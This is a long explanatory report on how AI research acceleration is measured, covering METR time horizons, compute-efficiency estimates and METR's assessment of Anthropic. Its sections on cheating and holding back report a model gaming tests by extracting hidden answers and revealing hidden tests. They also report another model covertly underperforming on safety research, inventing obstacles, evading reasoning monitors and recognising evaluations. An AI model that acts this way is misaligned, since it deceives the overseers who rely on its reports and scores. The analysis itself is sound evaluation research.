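METR's tasks include RE-Bench, which gives agents and human experts the same open-ended problems in machine learning engineering. When METR launched it in 2024, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored slightly higher when both had eight.

OpenAI's MLE-bench, from the same year, uses 75 past data science competitions and compares an agent's results with those of human entrants. In PaperBench, OpenAI's replication test, an agent must work from the paper alone. At launch, the best agents earned a medal in about 17% of the MLE-bench competitions and scored 21% on PaperBench. Models have since improved so much that these scores are mainly of historical interest.

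Two related benchmarks show how quickly models can reach top scores on such tests. On SWE-bench, models went from solving a few percent of the problems to nearly all of them in two years, according to Anthropic. CORE-Bench gives an agent the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results, which is easier than PaperBench's task. Success rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. Once every new model scores close to 100%, a benchmark can't show whether the next one is better. Time horizons were partly a response to this problem. They have no upper limit in principle, but in practice the longest available tasks limit what they can measure.

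### Models that cheat

METR counts an attempt as cheating when the model exploits a fault in the test or uses a forbidden method instead of solving the task. Automatic checks flag suspicious attempts, and several people review them. This process worked well enough while cheating was rare.

When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it submitted intermediate versions of its work that contained code to reveal the hidden tests. The estimated horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

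| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR did not consider any of these three treatments a robust measurement. Counting every case of cheating as a failure can make the horizon too short, because the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting the cases as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the upper end of the interval exceeds five years of full-time work. METR instead relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

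METR believes that the wording of instructions can also affect how often models cheat. A difference in time horizon between two models may therefore reflect how often they cheat, or how well METR detects the cheating, as well as a difference in ability.

### Models that hold back

A model can also perform below its ability. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that GPT-6 Astra had done this on some safety research without telling anyone. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks, and it completed about 16% of the graded items when the work was described as capabilities research and about 10% when it was described as safety research. GPT-5.6 Sol had shown essentially no such gap. Astra's drop was associated with its ethical doubts about the work, which in some cases involved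 teaching models to evade monitoring. OpenAI considered that an open refusal would arguably have been right in many of the cases where Astra had doubts.

A test score is therefore only a lower limit on ability, even if the model never cheats. The resulting horizon could be much too short. A drop in the success rate from 16% to 10% reduces the odds of success by about 42%. In the earlier example with β = 0.6, the same reduction in odds on every task would cut the horizon from 12 hours to about five. Someone checking whether a model had reached a dangerous level of research ability could conclude that its horizon still had to more than double, when the model was already at that level.

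Evaluators can check whether a model is holding back by giving it the same task under several descriptions, as OpenAI did. But if the model holds back equally under every description, its scores will match and the comparison won't detect it. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, and they might become less reliable. In September, OpenAI found that Astra-class models could evade monitors that read their written reasoning, though mainly when testers had told them to.

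Many models can also recognise when they are being tested. Three researchers writing in METR's *Notes* had AI agents explore 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests, and found that recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart. Transformer reports that Astra mentioned being under evaluation much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and that Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, concluded that this weakened its tests. Recognising a test does not prove that a model holds back in it, but it removes one obstacle to doing so.

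Undetected cheating makes a measured time horizon too long, and hidden underperformance makes it too short. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel. A credible horizon would need a published rate of detected cheating, the results under each way of scoring the cheating, and a comparison between several descriptions of the same work.

### From a horizon to automated research

A rising horizon is good evidence that AI systems could take over more tasks with a clear goal and a reliable way to check the result. In an example Anthropic gave in April 2026, Claude agents studied whether a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best achievable result. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. But people had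 chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

Whether a company uses an AI system for such work depends partly on how long the results take to check. Suppose a task takes a person 12 hours and an agent succeeds half the time. If checking takes two hours, and the person does the task by hand after a failure, delegating it takes an average of 2 + 0.5 × 12 = 8 hours of human time. If checking takes six hours, the average is 12 hours and delegating saves no time. The agent's horizon is the same in both cases. Measuring actual use requires records of real work, such as those OpenAI has begun to collect.

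The link to acceleration is weaker still, since a company may lack the compute to test what its agents produce. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for changes in the rate of public discoveries, with January 2026 as a possible turning point. By August, people were finding security flaws in software much faster than before, and mathematical results somewhat faster. Optimisations, such as faster algorithms, are the closest of the three to AI research, and their rate had not risen dramatically. Companies may have made such discoveries without publishing them, so AI research may still have accelerated. But METR's horizon is a single figure for a mixture of mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, so its rapid growth could not show which kind of discovery would speed up.

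## Estimates of gains in compute efficiency

Compute efficiency measures how little computation developers need to reach a fixed level of performance. If reaching a given test score takes half the computation it took a year ago, efficiency has doubled. It reflects what research has produced, whereas a time horizon shows what AI systems might contribute to research. Verbose code and insubstantial papers don't raise efficiency, because a new training method counts only if it achieves the same performance with less computation. But efficiency was rising quickly long before AI systems could help with research, and outsiders have to estimate it without knowing how much computation most companies use.

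Most estimates measure the efficiency of training a model, but some measure the efficiency of inference, which means running the finished model. The two are easy to confuse because their growth rates are similar. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 post, lists three well-known figures: Epoch AI's finding that the compute needed for training halves about every eight months, Dario Amodei's guess of a fourfold gain a year, and an estimate of about threefold a year based on the prices of openly released models. The third measures the cost of running models, so it doesn't confirm the other two. Developers can also trade one kind of efficiency for the other. A model that reasons at length before it answers may need less training to reach a given score, but it uses more computation for each answer.

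### Matching and regression

The simplest method is to choose a level of performance and find the model that reached it with the least training compute in each year. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at OpenAI, did this for image recognition in 2020. Their standard was AlexNet, a network that had won a major image-recognition competition in 2012. By 2019, researchers could match its performance with 44 times less training compute, a gain of about 1.7-fold a year.

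Matching requires several models that perform almost equally well and whose training compute is known, and there are seldom enough of them. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that fitting lines to a handful of models has produced estimates of gains as absurd as 30,000-fold a year.

A regression can use models of every size and quality. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, started from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's performance from its size and training data:

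L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text, so lower is better. N is the number of adjustable values in the model (its parameters) and D is the amount of training text. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and A, B, α and β are constants. The paper then assumed that better methods make a model behave as if it were larger and had more data:

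effective N = N × e^(g × years)

effective D = D × e^(h × years)

The regression finds the values of g and h that best fit several hundred language models from different years. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so the compute needed for a given loss falls by a factor of e^(g+h) each year. In the paper's result, this compute halves every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold gain per year and means that g + h is about 1.04.

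This regression assumes that all developers have equally good methods in any given year. If the companies with the most compute also have better or worse methods than the rest, it attributes some of the effect of methods to compute, or vice versa. The economist Parker Whitfill showed that this could bias the estimate in either direction, and the true growth rate might be as low as one-ninth of the estimate.

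Loss is also a poor measure of what people want from a model. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) instead combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale and estimated gains of about sixfold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, estimated gains of 16-fold to 60-fold a year. It fitted a line through the 2023–2025 models that performed best for their training compute.

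| Estimate | Performance held fixed | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Loss, 2012–2023 | 2.8 |
| Ho and colleagues | Merged benchmark scores | about 6 |
| MIRI | Capabilities, including later stages of training, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 |

The later estimates are higher, but that isn't good evidence that progress has sped up, because each measures performance differently. Epoch AI found that the error ranges of published estimates together span 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its own best guess is about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold.

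### Gains that depend on scale

All of these figures are usually interpreted as annual gains from a steady stream of discoveries. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify those discoveries. If efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, as the 2024 regression implied, the combined contributions of the main innovations should account for that gain.

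Gundlach and colleagues removed modern components one at a time from a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. For most components, the increase was less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch to Transformers from an older network called the LSTM, gave a 21.7-fold gain. Making all the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold gain, because some improvements partly overlap. Even with generous allowances from other studies for better data and for innovations they had not tested, the total stayed below 100-fold.

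The proposed explanation is that some innovations improve efficiency more in larger training runs. In the experiments, the advantage of Transformers over LSTMs grew from 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a more demanding one. Extrapolating this trend to about 1.3 × 10²² operations, roughly what a typical notable model of 2023 used, gives a 352-fold advantage. A better division of compute between model size and training data, known as Chinchilla scaling after a 2022 DeepMind model, contributes a further factor of 3.7, and everything else included contributes a factor of about 2.6. Multiplying these factors gives a total gain of roughly 3,360-fold. Transformers and Chinchilla scaling, the two innovations that depend on scale, account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

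A 3,360-fold gain over 11 years is about 2.1-fold a year, which is not very different from the 2.5-fold a year implied by the original 22,000-fold estimate. But the revised rate has a different meaning, because most of the growth came from using a few ideas at ever larger scale.

The measured rate of efficiency gain then depends on how fast compute grows, even if nobody discovers anything new. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of modern Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last, gains 63% a year in efficiency over LSTMs. They assume that compute grows 4.1-fold a year. If the gain is proportional to compute raised to some power s, then 4.1^s = 1.63, and s is about 0.35. The measured gain would have been 10^0.35, or about 2.2-fold, a year if compute had grown tenfold a year, and there would have been no gain if compute had stopped growing.

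The rate also depends on the model chosen for comparison. Measured against ordinary Transformers, the same series has a constant twofold efficiency advantage, so its efficiency doesn't grow at all. Progress is also slow for developers with little compute. In training runs of about 10¹⁶ operations, a decade of better algorithms may have increased efficiency only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold increase that Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistor counts, would give over ten years.

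The study's weak point is that it extrapolates to runs about 100,000 times as large as its largest LSTM experiments, which used less than 10¹⁷ operations. Epoch AI also points out that capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that few people have tried to scale up LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap.

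*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) suggests that the problem matters less inside AI companies. If an innovation makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵, a historical study that uses an old model as its reference would spread this increase over all the years in which compute rose from one level to the other. A company that compares its newest method with the one from a few months ago, at the scale it currently uses, would count very little of the increase. Davidson is guessing at how companies measure their progress, but an estimate that uses a recent reference model is more informative about current research than one that goes back to 2012.

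### Undisclosed training compute

Outsiders who estimate efficiency gains have reason to doubt their data as well as their methods. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) that public estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high. He said it had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10²⁶ operations. He also wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years, though he still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

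backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a forum post, notes that the figure includes the later stages of training and that Anthropic described many models as using "considerably less". A commenter there had put the initial training of the Opus 4 models at 3 × 10²⁶ operations. For any of those models that fell below Kaplan's limit, the guess was at least three times too high.

Overestimating a model's compute makes its training look less efficient than it was. The effect on the estimated growth rate of efficiency depends on which models' compute outsiders overestimate. Suppose one model needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train and another, released a year later, reached the same performance with 10²⁶, a threefold gain in efficiency. The table shows the gain an outsider would estimate after overestimating compute by a factor of two.

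| Overestimated model | Assumed compute, earlier model | Assumed compute, later model | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3 × 10²⁶ | 1 × 10²⁶ | 3 |
| Both | 6 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁶ | 3 |
| Only the later | 3 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁶ | 1.5 |
| Only the earlier | 6 × 10²⁶ | 1 × 10²⁶ | 6 |

Companies used to disclose more about their models, so the compute figures for older models are probably better than those for recent ones. If so, past estimates of efficiency growth are more likely to be too low than too high. But if researchers now revise the figures for 2026 models and not those for 2025, efficiency will seem to have surged in 2026, when people were looking for signs of automation.

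Kaplan gave an upper limit for most models but no figure for any particular one, so outsiders still can't calculate Anthropic's rate. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish as saying that Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors, although it can't see their data. If Anthropic is right, its efficiency would be a poor guide to the industry's.

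Kaplan's post also shows that efficiency estimates depend heavily on which measure of performance is held fixed. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's capability index. The improvement came from reinforcement learning after pretraining. An efficiency estimate based on loss would miss it, while one based on benchmark scores would show a large gain.

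Loss can also improve at a rate that has sped up more than progress on capability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cites a METR estimate that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. Progress on measures of capability has not sped up as much. Someone who tracked only loss would therefore conclude that OpenAI's research had accelerated far more than benchmarks suggest.

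### Efficiency as a residual

To calculate productivity growth, economists take the growth of output, subtract the part that more labour and capital can explain, and attribute the rest to productivity. Robert Solow introduced the method in 1957, and economists call the remainder the Solow residual. It includes anything the calculation leaves out or mismeasures. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that estimates of algorithmic progress have the same form. The conventional model is C = A × T, where C is capabilities, A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute, and researchers calculate A as C/T.

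The paper contrasts this with an extreme case in which good algorithms are useful only at a large enough scale:

C = min(A, T) × T

If A is 100 and T is 10, C is 100, and the conventional calculation gives an efficiency of 10. If automated research then raises A to 1,000, C stays at 100 and measured efficiency stays at 10, because there isn't enough compute to use the better algorithms. Automation could therefore greatly improve the algorithms before the residual changed.

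In practice the residual also includes better training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured its contribution by training models with every combination of representative methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. With 10¹⁹ operations per run, newer data improved efficiency 12-fold and newer methods 3.7-fold. The runs were small and the ten benchmarks were fairly easy, but the result suggests that much of what people have measured as "algorithmic progress" came from better data.

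Work on data is part of AI research, and AI systems can automate some of it, such as choosing and cleaning text. An indicator of research output should therefore include some of the efficiency gain from better data. But companies also pay outside experts to write training material, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data. A company that doubled its spending on data could raise its measured efficiency without doing any more research.

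Another contribution comes from distillation, in which developers train one model on the outputs of another. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of the language model BERT and needed about 3% of its training compute. The usual calculation counts this as an efficiency gain of more than 30-fold because it leaves out the compute used to train BERT, without which DistilBERT could not have been made. The same problem arises when a company uses little compute to train a model on a competitor's outputs. Distillation may explain part of the very high rates that MIRI found, since it lets developers catch up with much less compute than the first developer needed.

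Developers can also tune their models to well-known benchmarks, which raises scores more than it raises usefulness. A commenter on the MIRI post listed this and the gradual leaking of test questions into training data among the reasons to think the post's estimate is too high. Epoch AI thinks tuning should make people only slightly more sceptical of fast progress, because models also improve on other work.

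### What a change in the rate would show

Compute efficiency in image recognition had already risen 44-fold by 2019, when AI systems could contribute almost nothing to research. Efficiency can therefore grow quickly without automation, so only a change in the growth rate could be evidence of it. The size of such a change is easy to misinterpret.

Suppose that efficiency used to rise threefold a year and now rises 4.5-fold. The second number is 50% larger than the first, but progress is not 50% faster. Gains in efficiency multiply from year to year, so the right comparison is between their logarithms:

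ln 4.5 / ln 3 = 1.504 / 1.099 = 1.37

Compute efficiency is now improving 37% faster than before, so a tenfold gain takes about 18 months instead of about 25. Doubling the old pace of threefold a year would require a ninefold gain each year.

Outsiders would struggle to detect a change of 37%, because after one year efficiency would be only 1.5 times as high as the old trend predicted. Overestimating the compute of last year's model by 50% would produce the same apparent jump, and the public guesses about Claude models were sometimes wrong by much more. Several years of data would help, but by then companies might have automated a good deal more of their research.

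Even a well-measured change could have other causes, such as an increase in the compute available for experiments. Companies have been buying compute rapidly. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Those figures include the cost of serving customers, so they are only a rough guide to spending on experiments. With the weights that Kwa took from Greenblatt, doubling the compute for experiments multiplies the speed of research by 2^0.45, or 1.37. This would account for the entire change in the example, and a doubling takes six months at fourfold growth a year.

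Extra staff and compute don't always speed up research, because ideas get harder to find and the added effort may only maintain the old rate. So an analyst needs to estimate what the company's growing staff and compute would have achieved without AI, rather than assume that the rate would have stayed at threefold. Only the gain beyond that estimate can be evidence of automation. This gain is a second residual, and it includes all the errors of the first.

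A single discovery can change the rate too. The blogger nostalgebraist observed in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's benchmark performance began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length. Coding agents were not yet good enough to explain this. Anthropic's rate roughly doubled in late 2025, which many people attribute to coding agents, but it could be the same innovation reaching Anthropic a year later. A single innovation should raise the rate once, while growing automation should keep raising it.

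### Anthropic's training-script test

Anthropic tests more directly whether AI can improve training efficiency. It gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model, and Claude has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. The average speed-up rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026.

The result is good evidence that Claude became much better at this kind of work, but it is not evidence that Anthropic's own training became 52 times more efficient, or 17 times more efficient over the period (52/3). With a 17-fold gain, a training run that took three months in May 2025 would have taken about five days by the following April.

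Every model starts from the same code, which has a lot of room for improvement. Companies, by contrast, have already spent years optimising the programs they use for their largest models. If such a program uses 40% of the chips' maximum speed, a rewrite that performs the same calculations can make it at most 2.5 times as fast (1/0.4), however capable the AI system is. A larger speedup requires a method that needs fewer calculations, and researchers then have to check that it still works in a large model.

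Training can also become faster without becoming more compute-efficient. Gundlach and colleagues mention FlashAttention, which shortens training by making better use of a chip's memory without reducing the number of operations. It would improve a model's result on Anthropic's test but leave compute efficiency unchanged. A company that tracked only the number of operations would overlook the time saved.

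A company could measure the gain in real training by keeping last year's complete recipe, including the data, and training new models with both that recipe and the current one. Comparing the two at several scales, with equal compute for each, would show how far the gain depends on scale. Swapping only the data, as Patel and Han did, would separate better data from better algorithms. The most informative run would also be the most expensive, because the company would have to train a model at its current scale with a recipe it no longer uses. Smaller runs would be cheap, but they would miss innovations that help only at large scale. Davidson thinks that companies already make such comparisons every few months and wants them to publish the results. Outsiders could then calculate the rate of efficiency gains without guessing anyone's training compute, but they would still need records of staff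 and experiments to attribute a change in that rate to AI.

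## METR's assessment of acceleration at Anthropic

In autumn 2026 METR saw internal Anthropic records that outsiders lack when they estimate how fast the company's research is moving. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR thought AI was the main reason, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence for this before publication.

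### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR's assessment lasted from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined records of headcount and AI use. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's description of the other data it saw, which included measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the compute used for each, benchmark scores of unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Claude for free to analyse the data.

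METR's assessment had limits. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work.

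Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public. METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said this information could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

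Even the interviews have gaps. dprkay (2026) points out in *dprkay's Shortform* that one Anthropic researcher's "favored interpretation" appears in the published version only as a redacted non-AI factor. But publishing everything might not have settled the matter. METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure what to make of it.

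### How a capability index works

METR's public case depends mostly on a capability index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. Single benchmarks saturate too soon to show a long trend, and 2023 models would have scored near zero on a test that is hard for 2026 models.

Epoch AI's index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), solves this by estimating the capability of the models and the difficulty of the benchmarks together. The underlying equation is

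score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The curve has the same S shape as the one METR uses for time horizons, but here the difficulty comes from the models' own results and not from how long people take.

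A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the known scores. Models that have taken both an old benchmark and a new one link the two, so the index can compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 even if they share no benchmark.

An invented example with three benchmarks, all with a = 0.1, shows what the index adds:

| Model's capability | Easy benchmark (D = 120) | Medium benchmark (D = 140) | Hard benchmark (D = 160) |
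|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 73% | 27% | 5% |
| 145 | 92% | 62% | 18% |
| 160 | 98% | 88% | 50% |

Each model is 15 points better than the one before. But progress would seem to have slowed on the easy benchmark, where the gain fell from 19 percentage points to 6, and to have sped up on the hard one, where it rose from 13 to 32.

Anthropic's version, the AECI, includes internal benchmarks as well as public ones, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. The company can also use it to score unreleased models. Outsiders can see the scores, but they can't recalculate them without the internal benchmarks and models.

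METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which makes the index less reliable. In the example, a rise from 98% to 99% on a benchmark implies a gain of about 7 points in capability, the same as a rise from 50% to 67%. A few faulty questions could create or hide a gain of that size.

### Why a straight line is a convention

The zero point and the size of a unit on a capability index are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius. Neither affects the claim that progress is twice as fast, because shifting or rescaling the whole index changes both growth rates equally. Stretching one part of the scale more than another does affect it. Suppose that a company's best model scores 130 one year, 145 the next and 175 the year after:

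| Scale | Growth in first year | Growth in second year | Apparent acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| The index, C | 15 | 30 | 2.0 |
| ln(C − 100) | 0.41 | 0.51 | 1.3 |
| e^(C/30) | 49 | 216 | 4.4 |

All three scales rank the models in the same order, so choosing between the scales requires an assumption about how far apart the models are. In the ECI, that assumption is the S-shaped curve.

The curve represents how difficulty is distributed across a benchmark's questions. When a model improves, its score rises by the share of questions between its old level and its new one. If very hard questions are rare, even a large improvement near the top adds little to the score, so the index has to treat a small rise there as a large gain. Nobody can observe the distribution of difficulty directly. Brinsa reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on which distribution it assumed,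 and that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

Capabilities have often followed a straight line on such an index, so a bend in the line looks important. But dprkay suspects the index may tend to produce straight lines anyway, because people write harder benchmarks as models improve and companies train their models with the benchmarks in mind.

A straight line on the index corresponds roughly to exponential growth in time horizons. If horizons used to double every seven months, they grew 3.3-fold a year. At twice that pace, they would double every three and a half months and grow 10.8-fold a year. Both descriptions are correct, but "twice as fast" sounds much less dramatic than going from 3.3-fold to 10.8-fold.

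### The estimate and its reference period

METR found that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of scale or of which models to include.

| Analysis | Later growth divided by earlier growth |
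|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, with other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, before its latest internal models | about 1.7 |
| dprkay, with a one-time jump and a steeper slope from Claude Mythos Preview onward | 1.63 |
| dprkay, with the steeper slope starting ten weeks later | 1.69 |

Most of METR's team settled on "about twice as fast" after also considering the evidence that readers can't see, though they would not have been surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3. They were not simply confirming what they already believed. Mowshowitz notes that the team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

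The ratio depends as much on the earlier period as on the later one. According to dprkay, the recent trend is about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. Brinsa reports that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could exaggerate the later increase. If the company's normal rate had been 18 points a year, the ratio would be 1.6.

The estimated acceleration also depends on the chosen turning point, especially when few models come after it. When Anthropic fitted such trends for Mythos Preview in April 2026, growth was 1.9 times the earlier rate if the change began with Claude Opus 4.5, but 4.3 times if it began with Opus 4.6, which came out less than three months later.

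METR offers two explanations for why the figure falls to 1.4 when it includes all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would have inflated its apparent acceleration. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make Anthropic's trend the better guide. The figure may also be lower because OpenAI's progress had already doubled in speed in 2024, as nostalgebraist observed. Much of OpenAI's fast growth would therefore fall in METR's reference period and raise the rate with which later progress is compared.

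Unreleased models change the graph considerably. Mowshowitz acknowledges that with public models alone, one could argue that capabilities jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and otherwise grew at the old rate. A single jump can easily look like acceleration. If scores normally rise by 15 points a year and one unusually large model adds another 7, they rise by 22 points that year, about 1.5 times the normal growth. The next year, growth would return to 15 points.

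The unreleased models' scores kept rising steeply after Mythos Preview, which makes this explanation less likely. METR dated each of these models to when most Anthropic employees could use it. But some of the additional data points may add little new information. Two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones, and dprkay infers that they are different versions of the same pretrained models. Their scores differ from those of the public versions by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent pace.

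dprkay thinks a jump combined with a moderately steeper slope fits the graph quite well. Progress may have been about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached twice the old rate only recently. The published scores are too uncertain to rule this out.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If progress was twice as fast as before, it would have been 1.2 times as fast without AI's contribution. METR called this estimate substantially uncertain and thought that other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

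METR saw Anthropic's compute figures and was more confident in ruling out training compute as the cause of the acceleration. Training compute was already growing before October 2025, so it could explain faster progress only if its growth had sped up. This check relies more on records than on judgement, but outsiders can't repeat it because Anthropic doesn't publish the figures. Ruling out compute also leaves dprkay with the puzzle of why Mythos Preview was so much better than Opus 4.7. One possible answer is that Anthropic trained Opus 4.7 with less compute than the trend would suggest.

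That leaves everything else that improves algorithms and data, including AI, new staff, compute for experiments and luck. METR's reasons for how it divided the credit are redacted. The published interviews support more than one explanation. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Of the 11 researchers quoted, dprkay counts two who mentioned hiring. But hiring could explain an acceleration only if headcount had grown faster than before, since steady hiring would explain only steady progress.

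Compute for experiments is a more serious rival explanation. As Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, METR's statement about training compute doesn't cover it. Tadepalli uses the same formula as Kwa, with Greenblatt's weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute.

Suppose AI makes researchers K times as productive. They now have K times as many ideas to test, which makes each additional chip more useful. A company that can buy compute at a constant price should therefore use K times as much of it for experiments. Progress then rises by a factor of K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K. On a logarithmic scale, labour contributes 55% of the increase and compute 45%. Dividing METR's 80% in the same proportions gives 44% for AI's help to researchers and 36% for compute.

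This calculation describes what Anthropic should have done, but nobody outside the company knows what it did. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, METR's 80% would still be right if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling, or if Anthropic made less than a third of the best adjustment. Tadepalli finds the second condition hard to believe because AI companies think constantly about how to allocate compute. A sharply rising cost is more plausible, since every chip used for experiments is unavailable for training or for serving customers.

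The two percentages can also both be right. If Anthropic expanded its experiments because AI had made researchers more productive, neither increase would have happened without AI, so the full 80% is attributable to AI. Tadepalli's 44% is more relevant for deciding whether limits on compute would slow research.

The most sceptical explanation, from nostalgebraist, is that Anthropic benefited from reasoning training later than OpenAI did. The bend in Anthropic's trend appears in the ordinary ECI. Each company seems to have doubled its pace once, since the best models in the industry have not sped up a second time to reach four times their original pace. Epoch AI also found a clear acceleration in several capability measures around the release of reasoning models in 2024.

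METR partly agrees with this view of late 2025, since it allowed a large role for factors other than AI, but it disagrees about what has kept progress fast since then. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that reinforcement learning caused some of the speed-up by making progress easier, but thinks that AI's contribution to labour has also grown quickly. The graph can't show which view is right, because both imply a steeper line in 2026. METR had better evidence on the question, but Anthropic redacted most of it.

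### From doubled progress to researcher uplift

The day after METR published its assessment, Cotra used it to estimate how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's researchers. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Her estimate of about tenfold comes from a chain of assumptions, and changing any of them can change the result a lot.

The starting point is that AI has doubled the rate of progress while training compute kept growing at its old rate. If algorithms used to supply a share a of total growth, doubling the total requires them to improve faster by a factor of

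x = 1 + 1/a

If labour has a weight of w in research and the compute for experiments stays on its old trend, the uplift must be

U = x^(1/w)

| Share of past growth from algorithms (a) | Required speed-up in algorithms (x) | Uplift if w = 0.5 | Uplift if w = 0.55 | Uplift if w = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 9 | 7.4 | 39 |
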